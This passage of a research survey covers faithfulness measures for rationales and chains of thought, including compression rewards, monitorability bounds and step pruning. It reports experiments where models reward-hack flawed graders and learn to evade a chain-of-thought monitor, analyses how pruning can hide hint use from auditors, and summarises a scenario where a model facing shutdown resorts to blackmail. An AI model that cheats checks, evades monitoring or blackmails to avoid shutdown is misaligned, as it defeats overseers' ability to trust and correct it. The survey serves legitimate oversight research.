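Researchers still use both scores on large language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports them as changes in log probability, to test which parts of a supplied context a model relied on. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined newer versions that blank out words at random, using each word's importance score to set its probability. A method that scores every word highly may do well on sufficiency just because it keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the importance scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. After this change, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for models from the Llama and Mistral families.

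Deletion tests are also harder to interpret for large models, which can often answer without the input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. It may also refuse to answer a damaged text, or change its answer because a comma is missing. They concede that an explanation is suspect if it cites certain words as the basis for an answer that stays the same without them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports the same difficulty with generated biographies, since a model can write plausible sentences from memory after the source sentences are removed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapted such scores to chains of thought, and one score based on masking ranked two models in the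 opposite order to the one expected.

### Agreement with human rationales

Comparing a rationale with the words people marked avoids running the model on text with words deleted, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that it measures plausibility. The two kinds of score ranked methods differently in the ERASER results. Attention weights agreed with human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven tasks, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

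The standard set by human markings also varies. DeYoung and colleagues found that agreement between annotators was 0.85 for FEVER but only 0.62 for BoolQ, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may also give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

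### How much text readers need

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the common assumption that shorter rationales are easier to understand. They built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that extracts a rationale of any chosen length. They extracted rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text from 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. As a control, they used random selections of the same lengths.

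They recruited 200 workers on an online marketplace, of whom 110 took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments. In each assignment, a worker saw fragments of five reviews, one at each length, and guessed whether each full review was positive or negative. Rows of dots of random length replaced the missing words to hide the review's length. No worker saw the same review twice, because several versions together could have revealed most of it.

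When people saw only 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with randomly chosen text. The table shows how well they recognised negative reviews, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage.

| Share of the review shown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rationale | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
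| Random text | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that readers have most of what they need at around 40% of a review, more than the 10% to 30% that earlier work usually extracted. The two-point difference at 10% is too small to show that the rationales were worse than random text, and their significance test compares which answers people gave, not their accuracy. A safer conclusion is that the shortest rationales gave readers no visible advantage. The study covers one model and one kind of text, and longer documents or factual questions may need a different percentage.

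The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so guessing its label was the same task as guessing the review's true sentiment. A reader could succeed by understanding the film review, without any insight into the model. If the test had included reviews that the model got wrong, the two tasks would have had different answers on those reviews.

### What each score supports

A good comprehensiveness or sufficiency score supports a claim about only one model and one way of deleting text. It can help a developer choose between explanation methods for that model, if the selections are compared with random ones of the same length and nobody has tuned the model or the selections to the score. Using these scores to compare the faithfulness of different models' explanations requires the rescaling that Edin and colleagues propose. A low sufficiency score also doesn't show that the rationale was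 necessary.

An evaluator trained on random masks supports the claim that the selected words predict the label in the data. Accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence of this, because the new model may be predicting the label from the mask itself. Agreement with human markings can show that a model selects the passages people would select, which is useful to a developer if the rationale is meant to save readers time. A study like Shen and colleagues' can then measure whether readers get the right answer from the rationale and how much text they need.

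## Information theory applied to chains of thought

Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a reasoning trace takes time and money to generate, so developers have a reason to shorten traces. Some researchers do this with the same information bottleneck objective used to shorten rationales. *IIB-LPO* (2026), for example, trains a model to write traces that minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

That objective suits a predictor that sees only Z, whereas a language model also sees X. In the word problem about apples, a trace that just copied "has 23, uses 20, buys 6" would contain everything needed to determine the answer, so I(Z;Y) would be as high as possible. But the model can already read those numbers in the question, so the copy adds no information. Massoli and colleagues call this mismatch the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility".

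*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by removing the question before the model answers. The model reads the question and writes a trace of limited length, then the same model predicts the answer from the trace alone. This restores the single chain X → Z → O. Training rewards traces that make the correct answer more probable than an untrained model's trace does. On grade-school word problems, the trained model scored 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a matched model that could still see the question. The gap was larger on a broad set of exam questions (55.5% compared with 68.7%), but on three other tasks the two models were within 1.3 points of each other.

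This is the same guarantee that select-then-predict models provide, with the same gap. Viteri and colleagues say that their design makes the trace sufficient for the answer but does not make it reflect the internal computation, because the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace to fit. They found some evidence that the trace is not a code only the model can read. As training went on, the traces also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, a much weaker model.

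### The conditional objective

Massoli and colleagues leave the prompt in place and change the objective. They maximise

I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z)

In the conditional information bottleneck, the first term is the information the trace adds about the correct answer for someone who already has the prompt. The second term is still the information the trace retains about the prompt.

Under a strict reading, the first term is always zero, because the model writes Z from X alone, without seeing the correct answer, so Z can't carry any information about Y that X lacks. A reader with the question and unlimited time to think could work out "23 − 20 = 3" without the trace. But the trace affects whether a model with limited computation reaches the answer. Massoli and colleagues get a useful quantity by putting the model's own probability of the answer, given the prompt and the trace, into the formula. In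 practice, they replace that probability with a program that returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For the second term, they use the same kind of upper bound as the bottleneck for input masks. The fixed distribution is now a frozen language model Q that never sees the prompt:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[−log Q(Z)] − H(Z|X)

They leave the entropy term, H(Z|X), to the bonus for varied output that many reinforcement-learning methods include. The reward for one attempt is then

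reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + β Σₜ log Q(zₜ | the trace so far)

The quantity −log Q is a token's surprisal. It is about 0.1 nats if the frozen model gave the token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 nats if the probability was 0.01. A trace of 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats has a total surprisal of 2,000 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.3 at β = 0.00015 and by 0.1 at β = 0.00005. At the higher setting, cutting 200 such tokens reduces this penalty by 0.06, so the cut raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than six percentage points.

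### Length penalties as a special case

Many methods simply subtract a fixed amount for each token. Massoli and colleagues prove that this is the conditional bottleneck with a particular choice of Q, one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary V has |V| tokens, each has a surprisal of log |V|, and a trace of T tokens costs

β × T × log |V|

This is a penalty of α = β log |V| per token. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the penalty is 11.9β for every token, whether it is "so" or the number on which the answer depends.

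Under a second proposition, penalties for missing a target length correspond to a Q that is highest at the target and falls off exponentially on either side. The proof turns any penalty g(Z) into an implied distribution proportional to e^(−g(Z)). Since this works for almost any penalty, an existing method's fit with the framework is little evidence for or against the method. The practical claim that a language model is a better choice of Q than a uniform distribution needs to be tested by experiment.

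### Accuracy and length

Massoli and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on mathematics for 150 steps. The table shows average accuracy (%) and trace length (tokens) on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is a target-length penalty.

| Model | Before | β = 0.00005 | β = 0.00015 | Target length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8 / 6,747 | 46.3 / 5,101 | 45.7 / 4,814 | 39.7 / 2,334 |
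| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8 / 16,961 | 46.1 / 15,737 | 44.5 / 14,458 | 42.4 / 16,474 |
| DLER-1.5B | 43.7 / 2,799 | 45.0 / 2,621 | 44.2 / 2,484 | 43.9 / 2,583 |
| DLER-7B | 54.4 / 2,468 | 54.5 / 2,076 | 52.9 / 1,640 | 51.6 / 1,847 |

On DeepScaleR-1.5B, the lower setting raised accuracy by 1.5 points and shortened the traces by 24%. With a larger frozen model as Q, the traces shrank by half, to 3,370 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 44.7%. The accuracy gains are modest. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and most of the gain on Nemotron comes from a single benchmark.

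The comparison with a uniform Q is more informative. Massoli and colleagues tuned a uniform per-token penalty on DeepScaleR-1.5B and picked the version whose traces were closest in length to those of their language-model version. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the uniform version scored 46.0% with 5,224 tokens, while the language-model version scored 49.9% with 5,113. On DLER-1.5B the difference was 1.6 points. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a lighter uniform penalty that barely shortened the traces left DeepScaleR's accuracy at 48.1%, the same as before training.

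Massoli and colleagues also treat phrases such as "Wait", "Let me double-check", "Alternatively" and "I made a mistake" as signs of redundancy, and counted them in 1,432 pairs of traces. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, the count fell from 64.8 per trace with the most accurate uniform penalty to 34.2 with the language-model version. The rate per thousand tokens also fell, from 12.2 to 7.5.

Steps that are redundant for accuracy may still matter to a reader. One problem asks for the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. Before training, the model computed 98³, saw that it was too large, computed 97³, found a match and checked it again, using 965 tokens. The trained model used 210 tokens. Its trace gives the cube root as approximately 97, "since 97³ = 912,673". The answer is right and the trace is easier to read, but it shows no search, so a reader can no longer see how the model arrived at 97.

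Massoli and colleagues aimed to make reasoning more efficient, and they measured accuracy and length but not faithfulness. Other researchers have measured how such training affects oversight, as in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

### What the reward pays for

Two consequences for oversight follow from the form of the reward. Both are inferences, not experimental results.

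First, the reward depends on the correct answer, Y, and not on why the model gave its own answer, O. Two traces that have the same total surprisal and end in the right answer get the same reward, even if one describes the computation and the other only justifies the answer. The problem is worse for wrong answers, which an auditor may care about most. Training compares sixteen attempts at each question. If all sixteen are wrong, their rewards differ only by total surprisal, so training favours the trace with the lowest total, however little it explains about the error.

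The second is that the objective penalises a trace for restating the prompt, including any hint that influenced the model. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor guessed 12, and the model relies on this. Acknowledging this in the trace increases I(X;Z) but adds nothing to I(Z;Y|X), because the hint is already in X. Under the ordinary bottleneck, restating a correct hint would at least count as information about the answer.

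At the higher setting, the penalty for a sentence of 20 tokens at 3 nats each lowers the reward by only 0.009. But if all sixteen attempts are correct, small differences in this penalty are again the only training signal. The sentence could survive if writing it helped the model answer correctly, or if the model mentioned the hint too rarely for training to compare attempts with and without it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much disclosure is lost.

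### How much a monitor can gain from a trace

Anwar and colleagues study what a trace offers to someone reading it. Their monitor tries to detect an attribute A that depends on the prompt and the output, such as whether a program solves the task or only passes the tests it was shown. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy is the gain from reading the trace, and they prove that

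0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 I(A;Z|X))

with the information in nats. If the trace carries 0.02 nats about the attribute beyond what the prompt reveals, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2. A monitor that was right half the time without the trace could be right at most 70% of the time with it.

The proof starts from how much reading a particular trace shifts the probabilities of the attribute's possible values. The monitor's accuracy can't rise by more than the total shift, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The average of this divergence over all traces is the mutual information.

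The limit is generous. Another result from the same paper gives the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no attribute that the prompt leaves at 50/50, reaching 70% takes at least 0.119 bits (0.08 nats, not 0.02). By the same formula, 0.02 nats would allow only about 60%. Reaching 90% takes 0.53 bits, the same amount as in the report from the friend who was right about the coin nine times in ten, and reaching 99% takes 0.92 bits.

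Researchers rarely know in advance which attribute will matter, so Anwar and colleagues also consider I(O;Z|X), the information the trace provides about the output as a whole. It splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(O;Z|A,X)

Neither part can be negative, so a trace that carries no information about the output carries none about the attribute either. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring, but it isn't sufficient, because all of it may be in the second part. For example, a trace that only determines a program's variable names makes the program easier to predict but doesn't help a monitor tell whether the program cheats.

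A positive I(O;Z|X) isn't evidence of faithfulness either. It is positive when a model needs its trace to solve a problem, but Anwar and colleagues note that it can also be positive when the trace is a justification written after the fact or contains excerpts of the output.

### Information gap and elicitation error

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one. The ideal monitor would work out from the prompt and the trace how probable each output is, then judge each output for the attribute. A real monitor does both imperfectly. Write π for the model's true probabilities of outputs and q for the monitor's estimate of them. Write g for the true judgment of an output and v for the monitor's version. Anwar and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where

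ε ≤ E[D(π(O|X,Z) ‖ q(O|X,Z))] + E[D(g(A|X,O) ‖ v(A|X,O))]

The first term is the information gap, the monitor's failure to extract what the trace implies about the output. This gap would be large for the monitor in Guan and colleagues' example that could not read French. The second term is the elicitation error, which remains even if the monitor has full information about the output. The jury of language models that accepted an impossible memory overflow made this kind of error, since it had the answer and misjudged it.

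The two errors call for different remedies. A developer can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's traces and outputs, or remove it by using the model as its own monitor. Correcting elicitation error, in which the monitor judges badly, instead requires a more capable monitor, more time to think or a clearer definition of the attribute. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, because these models have little ability to write traces that only they can interpret.

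### Training for information about the output

Anwar and colleagues then propose rewarding models for higher I(O;Z|X), which requires no labels for the attribute. The training method already makes sixteen attempts at each prompt, so they can compare each output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all sixteen traces:

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [average over the 16 traces z′ of π(o | z′, x)]

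Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other fifteen. The average over all sixteen traces is about 0.097, so the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1 nats. With sixteen traces, the estimate can't exceed ln 16, about 2.8 nats. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the estimate is zero. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, scale it and cap it before adding it to the reward, so the per-token values they report can't be used in the bound on monitoring gain.

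They tested the method on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In the coding task, a program could score by passing two visible tests without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even an empty one. The monitor, a language model, read the prompt and the trace. In both conditions in the table, the reward also included the monitor's approval. Without the information term, the models learned to escape detection.

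| Task | Exploited the flaw (%), without → with | Solved properly (%), without → with | Monitor accuracy (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 → 11.9 | 25.4 → 71.2 | 28.5 → 88.9 |
| Mathematics | 96.9 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 19.0 | 6.4 → 94.3 |
| Lean | 98.4 → 25.8 | 0.6 → 23.3 | 0.8 → 51.2 |

The information term greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks. Models trained with correct scoring still did better, solving 78.3%, 23.6% and 34.1% of the problems.

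Monitor accuracy depends on how often the model cheats, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that the monitor became better at detecting cheating. With the information term, a monitor that always answered "not cheating" would score 88.1% on code, 98.7% on mathematics and 74.2% on Lean. The real monitor scored about the same on code and lower on the other two. Without the term, the monitor that always answered "not cheating" would score 28.0%, 3.1% and 1.6% respectively, again close to the real one. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the models cheating less. Guan and colleagues' score, which gives zero to a monitor that always answers "not cheating", would have distinguished better detection from less cheating.

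The coverage score of Emmons and colleagues, which measures how complete the written reasoning is, gives better evidence about the traces. On a scale from 0 to 4, the information term raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 on code and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout.

A model could raise I(O;Z|X) by copying its output into the trace. On Lean, 53% of traces contained the complete final statement, compared with none under correct scoring. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to drafting, and removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points on every task. But when they told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the reward favoured reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%.

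A deeper limit is that the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model could decode would score as well as one in plain English. In the same way, the friend who always misreports the coin still provides a full bit. Anwar and colleagues suggested computing the estimate with a different model, such as the monitor, but did not try it.

### Where compression and monitorability diverge

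The two training objectives look similar because each includes the information that a trace adds to the prompt. Massoli and colleagues reward information about Y, the correct answer, while Anwar and colleagues reward information about O, the model's actual output. Under both objectives, filler such as "Wait, let me double-check" adds no reward if the output stays the same.

The information term and the compression reward differ when the model errs or cheats. Suppose a trace includes the sentence "I will hard-code the two visible tests", and some of the other attempts at the same task solve it properly. The sentence makes the hard-coded program far more predictable, so the information term rewards it. The compression reward penalizes each of its tokens and gives credit only if the sentence makes a passing program more likely. The same applies to a wrong turn that explains a wrong answer, which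 provides information about O but earns no accuracy reward.

Rewarding information can lead to longer or shorter traces. With the information term, traces were 1.5 times as long on code as under correct scoring, 1.9 times as long on mathematics and 5.1 times as long on Lean. But with a smaller model on the coding task, a higher cap on the information reward led to the shortest traces of any reward setting. The reward also allows for a short trace that determines the output, because the information estimate is divided by the output's length, not the trace's.

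Some of the conflict comes from how Massoli and colleagues turned their formula into a reward. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on a task and sometimes doesn't, apparently at random, and its trace states which it will do. This choice doesn't depend on the prompt, so stating it adds nothing to I(X;Z), and in theory the compression objective doesn't penalise it. The reward does, because it penalises every surprising token and omits the entropy term that would have offset the penalty. An entropy bonus might remove part of this difference. Neither paper includes a model trained on both objectives together, so how they would trade off is unknown.

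Both objectives also miss an influence that acts in the same way on every attempt. If a hint makes the model answer 12 all sixteen times, the output doesn't vary, so I(O;Z|X) is zero whether or not the traces mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes a requirement that does cover this case, called completeness. In the notation used here, it is

I(X;O|Z) ≈ 0

A trace is complete if, once a reader has it, the prompt adds almost nothing to their ability to predict the output. If the hint changed the answer and the trace omits it, the prompt still helps to predict the output, so the trace is incomplete. A complete trace must therefore restate influential prompt content, which I(X;Z) penalises.

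The paper pairs completeness with sufficiency and necessity, because a trace may contain everything needed for the answer while the model answers directly from the prompt. To estimate how much a model relies directly on the prompt, the paper measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each token's internal representation, then calculates the prompt's share of that response. When a hint changed two models' answers, this share was lower for the model that acknowledged the hint more often. The comparison covers only two models, and local sensitivity is an approximation of the mutual information in the definition.

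## Removing steps from a finished chain of thought

"Shortening" a chain of thought can mean three things. Someone can edit a finished trace to give readers less to read. A developer can fine-tune a model on edited traces (train it further with them as examples) so that it writes shorter ones itself. Or a developer can apply length pressure during training, for instance with a reward that penalises every token.

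The model had only the original trace, not the edited one, when it produced its original answer. A model fine-tuned on edited traces writes a new trace and a new answer, so evidence about the old trace doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Editing and fine-tuning on edits both rely on experiments in which researchers remove or alter steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Truncating traces and inserting mistakes

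In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. Most of the model's traces were three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the remaining sentences didn't change its answer.

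In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace, and the original model continued from there. The original model was evidently using the trace in a question where 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

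The results varied widely by task. Averaged over the cutting points, truncation changed the answer about 44% of the time on algebra problems and 2% of the time on easy science questions. Inserting mistakes changed it 52% and 7% of the time, respectively. On seven of the eight tasks, having a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, perhaps because the larger model could more often answer without one. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, and that a trace written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

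Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) later applied truncation to much longer traces in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, using 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. For each trace, they found the shortest opening after which the model, forced to stop thinking, gave the correct answer. They counted the remaining steps as redundant. On average, these made up 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set, and 46% to 85% on the hardest problems.

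Two choices probably raise these figures. The shortest opening tested was one step, so if the model could solve a problem with no trace at all, its trace counts as almost entirely redundant. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, one step was enough for at least half the traces, which suggests such problems were common. The method also stops at the first correct answer, even if that answer was a lucky guess and a slightly longer opening would have led to a wrong one.

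Measured redundancy also depends on how researchers divide a trace. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found 33% redundancy when the units were paragraphs and 51% when they were sentences. It also found more redundancy on easy problems (58%) than on hard ones (34%).

### The True-Thinking Score

Truncation only shows how much of the end of a trace the model can do without. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, proposed a True-Thinking Score for individual steps:

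1. Record the answer the model gives after its full trace.
2. Cut the trace off after the step in question, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model gives to the recorded answer.
3. Alter the step by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers, and measure the probability again. If the step has no numbers, delete it.
4. Alter the numbers in all the preceding steps, then repeat both measurements.
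5. Average the sizes of the two differences.

Suppose that with the preceding steps intact, the probability is 0.90 with the original step and 0.85 with the altered one. With the preceding steps altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The score is

(|0.90 − 0.85| + |0.60 − 0.20|) / 2 = (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.225

A test that kept the preceding steps would have found an effect of only 0.05. The step matters much more when the model can't get the same information from earlier in the trace.

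Zhao and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters on school and competition mathematics and on common-sense questions. They counted a step as decorative, meaning it had minimal effect on the answer, if it scored 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most low-scoring steps were calculations, though some were checks of earlier work. In a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

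"Decorative" may be too strong a word for some of these steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step being tested, so an early step may score close to zero because the model is still far from any answer. A late check may score close to zero because the model is already certain. In one example, the model simplified an expression to cot x and then checked the result. Corrupting the check changed the probability of cot x by less than one in a billion. In normal use, the model could have noticed the discrepancy and gone back over its work, but the test gave it no chance to do so.

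### Pruning by sufficiency and necessity

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prune in a different way. They let a model try to manage without each step:

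1. Check the trace's answer against the answer key. If it is wrong, the trace isn't sufficient, and pruning stops.
2. Take the steps in order. Replace the current step with an alternative and have a model write the rest of the trace several times, avoiding the content of the original.
3. Have a validation model score each new trace for its logic as well as its answer.
4. Subtract the average of these scores from 1. Keep the step if the result is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise drop it.

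If nine of ten new traces get full marks and the other gets none, the step's necessity score is 0.1. If only two succeed, the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would drop the step in the first case and keep it in the second.

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the alternatives, the average trace on the MATH-500 benchmark shrank from 829 words to 215, and accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, traces shrank from 3,053 words to 1,639, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote both the traces and the alternatives, traces on grade-school problems shrank from 114 words to 27, but AIME traces hardly changed, from 531 words to 523.

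The algorithm uses the correct answers while it edits, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that pruning made the models better at new problems. When a different model writes the alternatives, the necessity score also depends on what that model can do without the step.

Sufficiency is trivial to achieve, since the single line "The answer is 9" is enough to make a model answer 9. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, therefore removed lines that gave away the answer. They also excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, and cut off everything after the point where the model had enough to answer. They then removed further steps as long as at least four of five sampled answers stayed correct and the remaining text was still reasonably probable given the problem. Across five models and two sets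 of mathematics problems, the remaining core averaged 18% to 31% of the steps in the already shortened trace. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that this core may be more informative to monitor than the full trace.

### Fine-tuning on pruned traces

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces, each with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, the model's traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%. (This is a one-third reduction, though they describe it as 66%.) On grade-school problems, traces shrank from 349 tokens to 279, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

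Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on the unpruned versions. The table gives accuracy (%) and average trace length (words) on MATH-500.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Unpruned examples | Pruned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4 / 1,442 | 81.6 / 1,457 | 78.2 / 912 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6 / 1,325 | 82.8 / 1,446 | 91.7 / 1,041 |
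| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8 / 1,744 | 59.8 / 2,043 | 86.7 / 1,031 |

Pruned examples shortened the traces of all three models without lowering accuracy, although the first model learned more from the unpruned ones. On the 2025 AIME problems, the models' traces became 26% to 59% shorter and their accuracy didn't change.

These results cover only accuracy and length, so they don't show what happened to the reasoning that the models no longer write down. A model trained on traces without rejected options may have stopped considering those options, or it may still consider them without writing them out. The new traces were at least present when the models answered, so researchers can test them directly, as they would any other trace.

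### Unnecessary steps and unused steps

All these methods identify steps that a model can do without, but the model may still have used them. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the model still needs a step to reach the correct answer, and they distinguish this from whether writing the step served no purpose.

Two steps can supply the same information. Suppose the trace for the apple problem reads "23 − 20 = 3. So 3 apples are left. 3 + 6 = 9." Deleting either of the first two sentences still leaves the 3 in the other. Both would therefore appear unnecessary in a test that deletes one sentence at a time, even if the model needs at least one of them.

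In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of grade-school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when told to answer directly. Deleting one sentence of the trace changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the particular steps are arbitrary. But the results would be the same if the model relied on steps that its trace stated more than once, because deleting one statement would leave another.

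The gap between 96% and 2% may be misleading. When shown only one sentence from the trace, the model gave its original answer 91% of the time. It would be surprising if almost any single sentence could raise accuracy that far, so the instruction to answer directly may itself have hampered the model. Three versions of that instruction all gave 0%, which rules out some problems with its wording but not the possibility that asking for a direct answer hampers the model.

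Nikankin and colleagues found further evidence of backup when they removed steps in random order. The surviving core was 22% to 33% of the trace, only slightly larger than with their best method. Since the order of removal matters so little, a trace probably contains several sets of steps that would each be enough to reach the answer. If so, a pruned trace shows one sufficient set, which may not be the one the model used.

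The True-Thinking Score partly addresses this by altering the preceding steps, but it leaves the question intact. If a model can recalculate 23 − 20 from the question, the step containing that calculation may score low even if the model originally relied on it.

Edited traces are also unfamiliar input, like the texts with missing words in the deletion tests for rationales. Randomly shifting every number in the preceding steps makes the trace contradict itself and the question. A model that detects these contradictions may ignore the trace and start again from the question, which would make the step under test look unimportant. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally.

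### Resampling the rest of the trace

A step can also matter because it affects what the model writes next. To measure this effect, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They defined the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in these continuations and in the second group.

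They compared this with forcing the model to answer immediately before and after each sentence. By that measure, calculations mattered most. When the model could continue reasoning, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack. An earlier plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, even if the calculation is what settles the answer.

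One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and led to the correct answer of 19 bits. The first count was one too high because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct final answer, but the forced-answer test did not detect this effect because the model had not yet done the calculation.

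The study covers only 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems chosen because the model sometimes but not always solved them. Bogdan and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't fully handle cases where any one of several causes would be enough to produce a later sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed part of that problem in a follow-up, *Thought Branches*. Because a model may write a removed idea again later, they resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and only then measured the effect on the outcome. They applied this to a test scenario in which a model facing shutdown finds compromising emails about the executive responsible and sometimes resorts to blackmail. In four models, sentences about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003).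 Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

They also tested how much unfamiliar edits distort such results by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces generally had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. When the model itself had generated sentences with the same meanings at that point, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether. An artificial edit can therefore make an influential kind of thought look unimportant.

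### What pruning removes from an auditor's view

None of these studies gave auditors pruned traces and measured what they missed, so we have to infer the losses from the pruning rules. A rule that keeps whatever is needed for the final answer need not keep rejected options. In the base-16 problem, the conversion to decimal is enough to reach the answer of 19 bits. A trace pruned to that calculation would omit the model's first answer of 20, the step where it noticed the conflict, and its explanation about leading zeros. An auditor would see a confident solution and could not tell that the model had nearly given a different one. Pruning by the resampling measure would probably keep more of these steps, since that measure ranks backtracking highly.

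Pruning is especially likely to remove sentences that mention an influence on the answer. If a sentence in the trace acknowledges a hint, such as a professor's guess, deleting that sentence may not change the answer, because the hint is still in the prompt. A pruning rule would then remove the sentence as redundant, though it may be the one an auditor most needs.

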